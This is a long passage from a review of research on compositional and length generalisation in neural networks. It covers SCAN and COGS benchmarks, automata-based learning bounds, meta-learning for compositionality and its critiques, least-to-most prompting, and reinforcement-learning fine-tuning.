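A model may also learn a rule that is correct for every training example but fails beyond a certain length. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the example of strings with one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Of the 31 strings of 0s and 1s with at most four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two is right for all 31 and may be simpler than one that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

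A network could learn the same kind of rule from SCAN's length split. No training command requires more than eleven JUMPs, but the test command "jump around left thrice" requires twelve. A network that can count JUMPs only up to eleven could therefore fit the whole training set.

Larger models do not necessarily avoid such rules. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 15-digit addition, and none could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers, however, generalized to 60-digit numbers. Beyond a certain amount, more training data of the same length made little difference.

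### When short strings determine the rule

Chen, Ma and Li (2025) answer this question for an idealised learner in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. The learner chooses among rules that assign yes or no to every string of 0s and 1s. It receives the correct answer for every string up to some length N and returns the simplest rule that fits them all. It succeeds if that rule is right for strings of every length. The same setup covers a model that writes sequences if each step is treated as a yes-or-no question about a string, such as whether JUMP comes next after a given command and the actions so far.

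Whether a learner can generalize to longer sequences depends on how long a string must be before different rules disagree on it. If two rules give the same answers on all strings up to length N, no learner can tell from those strings which rule produced them. A learner that picks the simplest rule fitting the data will find the correct one if every two rules up to that rule's complexity disagree on some string of at most N symbols, because the data then rule out every other rule that is equally simple or simpler. Chen and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than this one in the worst case.

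Their easiest theorem to state is about finite automata. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on its final state.

*Theorem.* Suppose an automaton with c states computes the correct rule for strings of 0s and 1s, and the training data contain every string of length at most N with its correct answer, where N is at least 2c − 2. Then any automaton with the fewest states among those that fit the data gives the correct answer for every string of every length.

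The figure 2c − 2 comes from comparing the correct automaton with any other that has at most c states. Together they have at most 2c states. We can group these states by the answer each gives if the string ends there, then by the answers after up to one more symbol, then up to two more, and so on. Once a round splits no group, no later round will. The first sort produces two groups, and there can never be more than 2c, so splitting ends after at most 2c − 2 further rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that point, the automata agree on all strings.

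For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Here 2c − 2 is 2, so the seven strings of length two or less, including the empty one, determine the rule for all lengths.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The data must be complete and free of errors, the correct rule must have a small automaton, and the learner must find the smallest automaton that fits the data, a problem for which no efficient method is known. Training a network by gradient descent on a sample of commands meets none of these conditions exactly. The theorem addresses only whether the short strings contain enough information to determine the rule.

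For some kinds of rule, such as context-free grammars, which can nest phrases to any depth, no program can calculate how long the strings must be. If one could, it could also decide whether two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length, and mathematicians have proved that no program can decide this in general. A sufficient length still exists for each level of complexity, as Mark Gold's work from 1967 implies, but it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. SCAN does not have this problem because its grammar is finite.

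### What Transformers can learn from short strings

Applying the theory to Transformers requires a measure of how complex a rule is for a Transformer. Researchers based theirs on RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that Transformers can perform. A program in the variant C-RASP can count how many symbols so far meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. For example, it can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by verifying that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 and is 0 at the end.

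A program can also produce the actions for "jump around left thrice" by counting. It writes LTURN when the output so far has equal numbers of LTURN and JUMP, writes JUMP when LTURN is one ahead, and stops after twelve JUMPs. These rules don't depend on position, so they work the same way at any output length.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that Transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have a short program in the language RASP-L. Huang and colleagues later proved a version of this for C-RASP and an idealised learner. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) describes the theory as highly successful at predicting which tasks show length generalisation in experiments. However, the theory does not specify how long the training strings have to be.

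Chen and colleagues gave the first such lengths for simple C-RASP programs. Their one-layer programs compare the number of 1s in a string with a fraction of its length, plus or minus a constant. Distinguishing rules with closer fractions takes longer strings. For example, the rules "more than 8/9 of the symbols are 1s" and "more than 9/10 are 1s" agree on every string with fewer than ten symbols, and first disagree on a string with nine 1s and one 0. If no number in the program is larger than T, strings of length on the order of T² are enough. For a restricted kind of two-layer program with K counting conditions in its first layer, the sufficient length grows like T to a power proportional to K.

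Izzo and colleagues reach similar results for idealised one- and two-layer Transformers by a different argument. For every long string, they construct a short one that preserves what the model's computation depends on, such as the proportions of the symbols it attends to. Two models that agree on all the short strings must therefore nearly agree on the long ones. In the one-layer case, the short strings must be longer if the weights are larger, the position codes have a longer period, there are more distinct symbols, or greater accuracy is required.

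Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that these results do not extend to C-RASP as a whole. Even for programs of depth two, no computable bound exists. They show that C-RASP can express arithmetic. A program can check, for instance, that a string has the form

xⁿ (zⁿ y **z**ⁿ **y**)ᵐ

where the bold letters are extra symbols that help the program keep the blocks equal by comparing counts. Such a string has n copies of x, m of y and n·m of the ordinary z, so it represents a correct multiplication. By joining strings of this kind, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues build, for any equation in whole numbers, a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide that for all equations, and a computable bound on the training length would provide one. Chen and colleagues' two-layer result survives because their restricted programs cannot express everything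 that depth-two C-RASP can, including the bracket check above.

The negative result applies to Transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If they round there too, they can count only up to a fixed limit, and a bound exists that is exponential in the size of the model. For example, a one-layer Transformer with p bits of precision can recognise strings with at least 2^p copies of the letter a. With p = 10, this rule rejects every string of fewer than 1,024 symbols, so no training string shorter than that can distinguish it from a rule that rejects all strings.

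Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues offer this as one reason why Transformers in experiments generalise to somewhat longer inputs but do worse on inputs that are longer still. They may be right, but their bounds apply to the hardest rules in each class and assume perfect accuracy at every length. SCAN requires at most 48 actions and involves only small numbers, so the bounds do not explain why a particular Transformer fails at 24 actions.

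### More strings or longer strings

These results assume that the learner sees every string up to a certain length, whereas real training sets are samples. Henry and colleagues bound the error when both the number of training strings and their length are limited. Their learner tries random settings of a Transformer's weights until one fits all the training data. The Transformer has no position codes and rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision. The training strings are drawn uniformly from all strings of at most K symbols over an alphabet of s symbols. Then, with high probability, the error on random strings up to any length M ≥ K is at most

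ρ · B / (N · a(K))

Here N is the number of training strings, B grows with the sizes of the trained model and the smallest model that computes the correct rule, and ρ is s/(s − 1). The factor a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each succeeding with probability 1/s. The length C depends on the two models and corresponds to 2c − 2 in the case of automata.

The trials come from representing the comparison between the learned model and the correct one as an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. From any state it can still leave, a random next symbol moves it to a new state with probability at least 1/s. After at most C such moves, it reaches a state it can never leave. A training string is informative about long inputs if it brings the automaton to such a state.

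With two symbols and C = 10, a string of length 10 has a probability of 1/1,024 of ten successes. At length 20, the probability of at least ten is about 0.59. Doubling the length reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 600. Lengthening the strings further would reduce that number by less than half, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Below length 10, a(K) is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, however many strings there are.

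Henry and colleagues used one task that illustrates the threshold, in which the model has to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. The answer is no for any string with fewer than 15 symbols, so a million such strings would fit the rule "always answer no". Only about three in a million random strings of exactly 15 symbols contain every letter.

They trained Transformers by ordinary gradient descent on this task and two others, and tested them on strings five times longer than those in training. Longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of examples needed, as the theory predicts. More complex rules required more strings and longer ones, but the size of the trained model made relatively little difference. The experiments support the form of the trade-off but not its exact numbers, because the constants in the bound are far too large to predict a realistic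 training set.

### Length transferred from a related task

Cai and colleagues found that training on a longer, related task could provide the missing length. They trained Transformers on a main task with short inputs together with one or two auxiliary tasks with longer ones:

| Main task (longest training input) | Auxiliary task (longest training input) |
|---|---|
| Addition (16 digits) | Addition without carrying, and marking where carries occur (32 digits) |
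| Addition (16 digits) | Subtraction (32 digits) |
| Reversing a string and switching upper and lower case (16 characters) | Each of the two operations separately (32 characters) |
| Tracing a search through a maze (32 nodes) | Finding the shortest path (64 nodes) |

Models trained only on the main task did not generalise beyond its training length. Models also trained on the auxiliary tasks often did, in many cases to about the auxiliary tasks' training length. The copying control described earlier did not help, nor did training on reversing strings when the main task was to copy them. So longer inputs were not enough, and the tasks had to have something in common. Cai and colleagues report that transfer correlates with both tasks using the same attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. This does not show whether sharing heads causes the transfer.

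The effect was also unreliable. Models that differed only in their random starting weights gave very different results, and accuracy on the longer additions fluctuated a lot during training. Cai and colleagues found that the two tasks performed most alike across input lengths when the auxiliary inputs were between half and twice as long as the main ones. Part of this similarity is expected even without transfer, because tasks with similar training lengths tend to fail at similar lengths.

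The two auxiliary tasks for addition resemble the two countdowns for SCAN. Each task trains one component of the procedure on sequences longer than any used to train the full procedure.

### Splitting a long problem into short ones

Yang, Li and colleagues tried to keep the model from having to read long sequences. They trained six-layer Transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. In the usual method, chain of thought, the model writes all its intermediate steps into one growing sequence and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model opens a separate sequence for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. For the expression above, it opens one sequence for square(double(2)) and, from there, another for double(2). The second returns 4, the first returns 6 (the last digit of 16), and the original sequence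 adds 1 to get 7.

Both models trained on the same worked computations, with at most 595 symbols each. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

| Length of the computation, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
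| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Chain-of-thought accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing a digit. Lack of capacity does not explain the failure, since Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought Transformer can imitate the recursive one with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more parameters. With enough training data, the two performed about equally well on new problems of the same length as in training. But a model with access to the whole computation can also fit the training data with rules that use irrelevant parts of that computation, and some of those rules are simpler than the correct one.

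To test this explanation, they planted such rules in the data. In one case, the final answer in training always matched a value returned by a subproblem deep in the computation. When they removed this link in the test data, the chain-of-thought model still gave the planted value 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time, while the recursive model, which had no access to that value, was right 87.3% of the time. In another case, the answer in training depended on whether it stood at an odd or an even position in the sequence. The chain-of-thought model relied on the position and scored 9.7% in the test, against 99.7% for the recursive model. So a network can fail on longer inputs because it has learned to use position as a clue.

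A recursive model could handle "jump around left thrice" by solving "jump around left" three times in separate sequences, each no longer than those in training. It would need training examples that mark where each subproblem begins and ends, and, as with the countdowns, someone who knows the task's structure would have to supply those marks. Even with this approach, accuracy dropped to 76.4% in the longest computations because some subproblems' sequences were longer than any in training.

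## Meta-learning, pretraining and reinforcement learning as remedies

The countdowns and the recursive models each depend on knowing the structure of one task. In 2018, Lake and Baroni suggested a more general approach: training a network on many small problems with similar rules. They did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and called the method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). They presented the result as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

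### Practising on hidden grammars

The add-jump training set neither rewards a network for using "jump" in longer commands nor gives it practice at doing so. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, attribute several long-standing weaknesses of neural networks to a lack of this kind of incentive and practice. MLC provides both by training the network directly on this kind of generalisation.

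Training consists of 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated miniature language. Each language is built like the coloured-circle language of the 2019 experiment with people, with four colour words and three functions. The network isn't given the rules, only 14 study examples of instructions with their outputs, and must answer 10 new queries. The words change meaning between episodes, so memorising meanings doesn't help.

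Lake and Baroni kept the 2019 language itself out of training and reserved it for the test. These are some of its instructions, with one possible assignment of words to meanings:

| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| zup | YELLOW |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |

"Fep" is the tripling function, "blicket" the alternating one and "kiki" the reversing one, so the answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. "Zup" corresponds to "jump" in SCAN and appears only on its own in the study examples.

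The network is an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. It reads the study examples and the query as one long string, and training maximises

p(output | study examples, query)

where ordinary training on SCAN maximises p(output | command). The weights do not change during the test, so the network has to work out a new language while it reads the string. Large language models do much the same when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt, which is known as in-context learning.

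### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the queries exactly as the rules require. They got 72.5% right when the output was longer than any in the study examples. A Transformer of the same design trained only on the 14 study examples got nothing right in ten runs. The best MLC network got everything right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers from the network's probabilities, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer outputs.

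Lake and Baroni built in the match between 82.4% and 80.7%, so it is weak evidence that the network behaves like people. For one training query in five, they replaced the correct answer with a mistake of the kind people make, and they chose that proportion to fit human accuracy. Roughly the same queries were hard for the network and for people (a correlation of 0.79 over ten queries), which is better evidence. But their mistakes were distributed differently. In 56.3% of its errors, the network translated each word into exactly one circle, compared with 24.4% for people.

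A symbolic model that contained the rules and made human-like mistakes predicted people's answers as well as MLC did. MLC's predictions were better than the symbolic model's on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of unknown instructions without any examples.

### SCAN with shuffled meanings

SCAN has one fixed language, so Lake and Baroni had to create episodes from it. In nearly all episodes, a program shuffled the words "walk", "look", "run", "jump", "left" and "right" among themselves, and separately shuffled the six actions. At test time the words had their normal meanings, and on the add-jump split one of the ten study examples was always "jump" with the output JUMP.

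| Test | Same Transformer design, ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| Add-jump split | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| "Around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| "Opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, 18 kinds of lexical gap | 93.9% | 99.1% |

The shuffling turns a training command such as "walk twice" into "jump twice" in some episodes. Patel and colleagues' objection to generated data therefore applies in part, since "jump" occurs in longer commands during training. But its action changes from episode to episode, so the network still has to learn from the study example that "jump" means JUMP. Lake and Baroni also had to supply less information than Gordon and colleagues did for their equivariant networks, because they listed the words whose meanings change but not which action belongs to which word.

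Meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) got nothing right on the three types of structural generalization in COGS or on the SCAN length split. Equivariant networks cannot solve the length split either, because they generalize by swapping words, which does not help with longer sequences.

Lake and Baroni say that MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries differ systematically from its study examples. It does not carry over to new kinds of episode. MLC therefore trains a network to handle one kind of shift, the one between study examples and queries, but does not make it robust to shift in general.

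### Failures on neighbouring queries

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a released network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the reserved language and its study examples but generated 100 new queries at random and tried each one under every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under all assignments, 24 under some and 25 under none. Some of the 25 may have required more than eight circles, the longest output in training.

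Length does not explain the network's errors on the query they examined most closely, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", which needs six circles. The network got it right under 46% of the assignments, although it had mastered the same query with "zup" in place of "dax". Accuracy was 16% when the word learned alone meant yellow and 62% when it meant green, and nothing in the rules explains the difference.

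The network could learn a function that repeats a circle two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one that repeats it nine times or leaves it unchanged. It could not copy such outputs even when they appeared in its study examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any rules of length four, and these could not reliably repeat a circle four times, even though their training included shorter and longer rules.

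In 2025, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* disputed the claims made for MLC. Some of its authors joined Hannah Willkomm for a larger re-evaluation in November 2026, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They trained the Transformer again, along with an LSTM, and tested the three networks Lake and Baroni had released.

On the standard benchmark of 200 unseen grammars, the new Transformer got 95.2% of queries right and the LSTM 87.8%. But Willkomm and colleagues found that the benchmark requires little that is new. In 178 of the 200 grammars, the three function rules combine forms that also occur together in training, with different words and colours. Most training queries are short, and about three-quarters use at most one function.

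They then lengthened the queries while keeping outputs to at most eight circles. The Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word queries, although the training data included all of these lengths. Accuracy was 16.3% at nine words and below 1% at ten or more. Lake and Baroni's condition predicts the collapse beyond eight words, but not the decline between two and eight.

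More study examples could also make the Transformer less accurate. A version trained with 15 per episode answered 88% of queries correctly when given 25 at test time and 41% when given 40. The longer input string may have caused the drop in accuracy, but a learner that had extracted the rules should still be able to apply them after seeing more examples.

### Two rules in a chain

One experiment stayed entirely within the lengths and kinds of rule that the network had practised. Each language had a word f that reverses the order of what stands on either side of it, like "kiki", and a word g that keeps the order. The study examples showed each function alone and both ways of combining the two, and they left only one possible answer to every query. With the colours from the table above, a typical query would be

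dax f wif g lug f zup

In these languages g binds more tightly than f. "Wif g lug" gives GREEN BLUE, and the two f's reverse the order of the three pieces around them, so the correct output is YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

The Transformer got 0% of these fgf queries right but all of the equally long queries with three f's. About 80% of its answers to fgf queries were what three f's would have produced, in this example YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED. Willkomm and colleagues then tested the two steps separately, using one query for the inner expression, such as "dax f wif g lug", and another for the outer step with the correct inner result filled in, such as "wif lug dax f zup". The Transformer got both right in 98.8% of cases.

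This is stronger evidence against MLC than its failures on long queries. A system that infers the rules and applies them step by step could not solve both halves and always miss the whole. Lake and Baroni also released a network trained on data without human-like mistakes, and it showed the same pattern, so neither those mistakes nor chance in the single retraining run can explain it.

Lake and Baroni appear not to have published a reply to either critique, but Lake suggested that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the study examples, in case the fixed order had caused the problem. Shuffling helped only partly, raising accuracy on the "dax blicket zup" query from 46% to 64%.

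Nobody has yet tested people on the new queries, which matters because MLC is claimed to have human-like systematicity. People might also fail on a chain of two unfamiliar rules, though probably not on every such query. Willkomm and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not look inside the networks. They also did not try a wider range of training episodes, which is the obvious response on Irie and Lake's view. They argue that practising the missing combination would only add one more familiar structure. This is plausible, and it could be tested by training networks on some chains of two rules and testing them on chains left out of training.

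### Prompting on SCAN in 2022

Irie and Lake point out that large language models already get something like MLC's training, because they learn to predict the next word in very diverse text, much of which contains examples followed by more cases of the same kind. This pretraining might supply the practice that SCAN's training commands lack.

An early success came in 2022, when Denny Zhou and colleagues reached 99.7% on SCAN with a pretrained model and 14 examples, less than 0.1% of the usual training data. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, explain the method, called least-to-most prompting. One prompt shows the model how to break a command into smaller ones. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the parts are:

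- "look right"
- "look around right"
- "look around right thrice"
- "walk twice"

A second prompt contains the 14 examples and asks the model to translate the first part of the command. The program adds the model's answer to the prompt and asks for the next part, so the model can build each answer from the previous one instead of translating a long command in one step.

As with the countdowns, a person supplied the structure, this time by writing eight examples of how to break down a command. SCAN suits the method unusually well because it has only eight words that combine or modify others, they apply in a fixed order, and "walk twice" always means WALK WALK. In the CFQ questions, the translation of "a art director" depends on the sentence, so Drozdov and colleagues had to add a parsing stage and choose new examples for each question. This got them to 95% on the CFQ splits with maximum compound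 divergence, where the models that Keysers and colleagues trained from scratch had scored below 20%.

### Larger models and public test data

The evidence that making a model larger helps by itself is weaker than the evidence for prompting a large model. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, who compared pretrained models of different sizes on translating sentences into formal representations. When they fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task), larger ones did no better or did worse on new combinations. With examples in the prompt, larger models did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

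Later work suggests that size helps if the data have enough variety. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of training data for vision models separately from the number of concepts and combinations in it. They found that greater diversity improved generalisation to new combinations, but more data alone did not. This agrees with Patel and colleagues' SCAN experiments, in which adding verbs helped even without a larger training set. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that larger models and datasets can produce generalisation to unseen combinations of tasks if training covers the parts well enough.

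Results on SCAN itself have become hard to interpret because anyone can download the dataset with its answers, and papers have printed the rules and worked examples since 2017. Training data taken from web pages may include "jump twice" with its translation, or the rule for "twice" in plain words. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check.

Pretraining on ordinary English teaches a model that "jump" is a verb like "run", even if the training data doesn't include SCAN. The add-jump split withholds this information, so a high score from a pretrained model doesn't show that it learned to use "jump" from a single example.

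Languages invented for the test avoid much of this problem. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 got 58% right when Lake and Baroni gave it their coloured-circle task in 2023. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this score is a 2023 baseline and doesn't show the limit of what pretraining can do.

A low score on a public test is easier to interpret than a high one, because leaked answers could only have raised it. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two pretrained models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The models averaged 81.1% and 78.7% on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, four times the scores of the networks trained from scratch. On SCAN's length split they scored 11.9% and 18.4%, below the 20.8% that the best recurrent network scored in 2018 without pretraining.

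### Rewarding the whole answer

Fu and Liu's main question was whether reinforcement learning could improve on those scores. Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting each next symbol of the correct output. In reinforcement learning the model writes complete answers, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more probable. Fu and Liu sampled eight answers per command and compared each answer's reward r with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

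advantage = (r − μ) / σ

In the simplest version, r is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that command. Fu and Liu therefore fine-tuned the models first, because reinforcement learning from the start was unstable. They also tried a composite reward, which gives partial credit for using the right actions and for arranging them in the right pattern.

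| Training | Llama, length split | Qwen, length split | Llama, "turn left" | Qwen, "turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.9% | 18.4% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| + exact-match reward | 18.5% | 22.7% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| + composite reward | 23.4% | 21.8% | 70.7% | 78.8% |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled Llama's score on the length split, but the new score was still barely above the 2018 network's. On the "turn left" split, both models stayed below the 90% that Lake and Baroni's LSTM had reached.

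A further test shows where the gains came from. Fu and Liu sampled several answers to each command and counted how often at least one was right:

| Training | One answer | Five answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| + exact-match reward | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| + composite reward | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

With ten attempts, the three models perform almost equally well. The fine-tuned model could already produce nearly all the correct answers that it gave after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made it choose those answers more reliably but hardly extended the set of commands it could solve.

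Fu and Liu also grouped the test commands by the length of the correct output: 24–26 actions, 27–30, 31–35, and 36 or more. For every kind of training, accuracy was highest in the shortest group and generally declined as outputs got longer. The advantage of reinforcement learning was clearest in the shortest group. By the count used earlier for the length split, that group has 1,296 of the 3,920 test commands, or 33%. A model that got all of those right and every other command wrong would therefore score higher than any in the table.

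The ceiling near 24% may also reflect the phrases missing from training, such as "walk around left thrice". Only 20% of the test commands contain none of them. Fu and Liu did not break down their results by phrase, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure is due to length and how much to the missing phrases.

The model with the composite reward matched the pattern of actions at 92% of output positions but got only 23% of complete outputs right. Many of the outputs scored as failures under exact-match accuracy on this split are therefore long answers with a few mistakes.

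### Training on single steps and on whole tasks

Reinforcement learning might help more if the training tasks were better chosen. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared two kinds of training task, using operations on data structures instead of SCAN commands. One copy of a model practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a list, and another practised sequences of operations, where each step starts from the result of the last. The main model was Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30.

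Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but carried over poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap widened when the model had to alternate between inserting and deleting, and was widest for segment trees, where separate lines of computation must merge. There, the model trained on single operations was almost perfect on them, but its performance on the whole task fell quickly to nearly zero as length increased. Training on whole tasks did much better but also declined steeply with length.

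He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions. Fine-tuning did well at the trained lengths but dropped sharply beyond them, while reinforcement learning held up better. This result is more favourable than Fu and Liu's, but it comes from different tasks and newer models. The three models He and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters, so neither paper shows what the largest models of 2026 would do.

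Their explanation for the asymmetry comes with a bound. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations. Then

probability of failing a whole task ≤ C · ε

The factor C measures coverage. It is the largest value, across all situations that can arise, of the expected number of times a situation comes up in a correct solution divided by its share of the single-operation training tasks. If a task has 20 steps and its situations come up in the same proportions as in training, C is 20, and an error rate of 1% on single operations guarantees a failure rate of at most 20%. But if some situation comes up twice in an average solution and makes up only 1% of the training tasks, C is at least 200. With the same error rate, the bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

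The ratio is undefined for any situation that never occurs in the single-operation tasks, for the same reason that importance weights fail outside the training support. Segment trees create such situations because several operations are sometimes ready at once and the model has to pick one, a choice that never arises in a task with a single operation. Even perfect accuracy on single operations then puts no limit on how often the model fails the whole task.

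## What success or failure on a held-out split can show

The bound from He and colleagues gives no guarantee for situations missing from the training tasks, and every test command in the add-jump split is such a situation. The training commands don't determine the right answers to the test commands, so both high and low scores are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Two rules that fit the same training set

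Two simple functions give the same outputs on the whole add-jump training set but different outputs on the test set. The first, the composing rule, consists of SCAN's interpretation functions. The second, the memorising rule, gives the same outputs as the first for commands without "jump", but outputs the single action JUMP for every command that contains "jump".

| Command | In training? | Composing rule | Memorising rule |
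|---|---|---|---|
| "run twice" | yes | RUN RUN | RUN RUN |
| "jump" | yes | JUMP | JUMP |
| "jump twice" | no | JUMP JUMP | JUMP |
| "walk after jump left" | no | LTURN JUMP WALK | JUMP |

Both rules are right on every training command, so a network that followed either one with full confidence would have zero training loss, and the loss cannot distinguish them. On the test commands, the composing rule scores 100% and the memorising rule 0%. Many other functions fit the training commands equally well, including one in which "jump" means JUMP on its own and WALK in longer commands.

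Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, set up this pair of rules for the add-jump split. They illustrate the general problem by asking what f(4) is if f(3) is 6. It is 6 if f always gives 6, 7 if f adds three, and 8 if f doubles. All three rules fit the one example, so the learner's answer reveals its inductive bias. Similarly, a near-zero score on the add-jump split shows that a network trained in a particular way learned some function other than the composing rule, but not that the network was unable to compute that rule.

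### Measuring inductive bias directly

Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each kind of network 100 times on the same tiny training set, changing only the random seed, and counted how many runs matched each candidate rule on every new input. In one task, the only training example paired a string of 40 a's with a string of 40 b's, and the new inputs had between 30 and 50 a's. All 100 LSTMs without attention wrote one b for each a. More than 90% of the convolutional networks and more than 97% of the Transformers wrote 40 b's regardless of the input's length.

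The length of the example could change the rule a network learned. When the example paired 10 a's with 20 b's, 95% of the LSTMs without attention learned to add ten. When it paired 20 a's with 40 b's, 94% learned to double.

Counting perfect agreement misses networks that come close to a rule without following it exactly, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also used a second measure, description length. After the initial training, they revealed the answers that one rule gives to the new inputs, one at a time, and retrained the network after each. The description length is

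L = −Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ), summed over the revealed answers

where p is the probability the network gave to answer yₜ just before seeing it. The total is small if the network already expected the rule's answers or picked them up quickly. Comparing the totals for two rules shows which one the network is biased towards.

One experiment used a miniature of SCAN in which each of 40 symbols has its own output and "thrice" repeats that output three times. The training data included every symbol alone but only some of them after "thrice". For the other symbols, a rule that memorises the training examples ignores "thrice" and gives the output once.

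| Network | Symbols shown after "thrice" | L, composing rule | L, memorising rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 6 | 131.6 | 29.7 |
| Convolutional | 36 | 1.4 | 49.9 |
| LSTM with attention | 6 | 659.9 | 164.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 36 | 62.3 | 70.9 |
| Transformer | 6 | 1,235.0 | 53.9 |
| Transformer | 36 | 147.8 | 6.4 |

With six symbols, all three kinds of network were biased towards memorising. With 36, the convolutional networks clearly favoured composing and the LSTMs slightly favoured it, although none of the 100 LSTMs followed either rule perfectly. A pass-or-fail test would therefore not have shown the change in the LSTMs.

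The Transformers still favoured memorising, but this depended on their settings. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni enlarged the embeddings from 16 numbers to 256, the composing rule had the shorter description for Transformers too (70.8 against 107.5). Such reversals occurred in only three of the 136 settings they tried. Inductive biases are therefore fairly stable, but "Transformers memorise" applies only to particular Transformers, trained in a particular way.

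### Four explanations of one low score

A low score on a held-out split has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The network cannot represent the rule | Look for weights, found by any means, with which the same network computes it |
| Training does not find the rule | Keep the network and the data, and change the training procedure |
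| The data do not determine the rule | Retrain with another random seed, or add informative data |
| Surface details of the benchmark get in the way | Rewrite the inputs or outputs without changing their meaning |

Lake and Baroni's results on SCAN's random split rule out the first cause, that the network cannot represent the rules. Their overall best network was almost perfect on that split's held-out commands, which included composed "jump" commands and outputs of up to 48 actions. Some setting of its weights therefore computes nearly all of SCAN. The same weights would fit the add-jump and length training sets almost perfectly, so the low scores on those splits must have another cause.

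The network learned its training commands, so training did not fail in the ordinary sense either, but the function it learned differs from the composing rule. The training procedure influences which function a network learns. Bastings and colleagues held back a tenth of the training commands and used them to decide when to stop training. Their GRU with attention, which had already scored ten times the best add-jump result of 2018, reached 58.2% after they added a single longer "jump" command to the training set. Lake and Baroni's overall best network had got 0.1% right with one such command. On the French translation test with "daxy", the GRU got 70.8% right, against 12.5% in 2018. Bastings and colleagues changed the architecture as well as the procedure, so the gains can't be attributed to either one alone.

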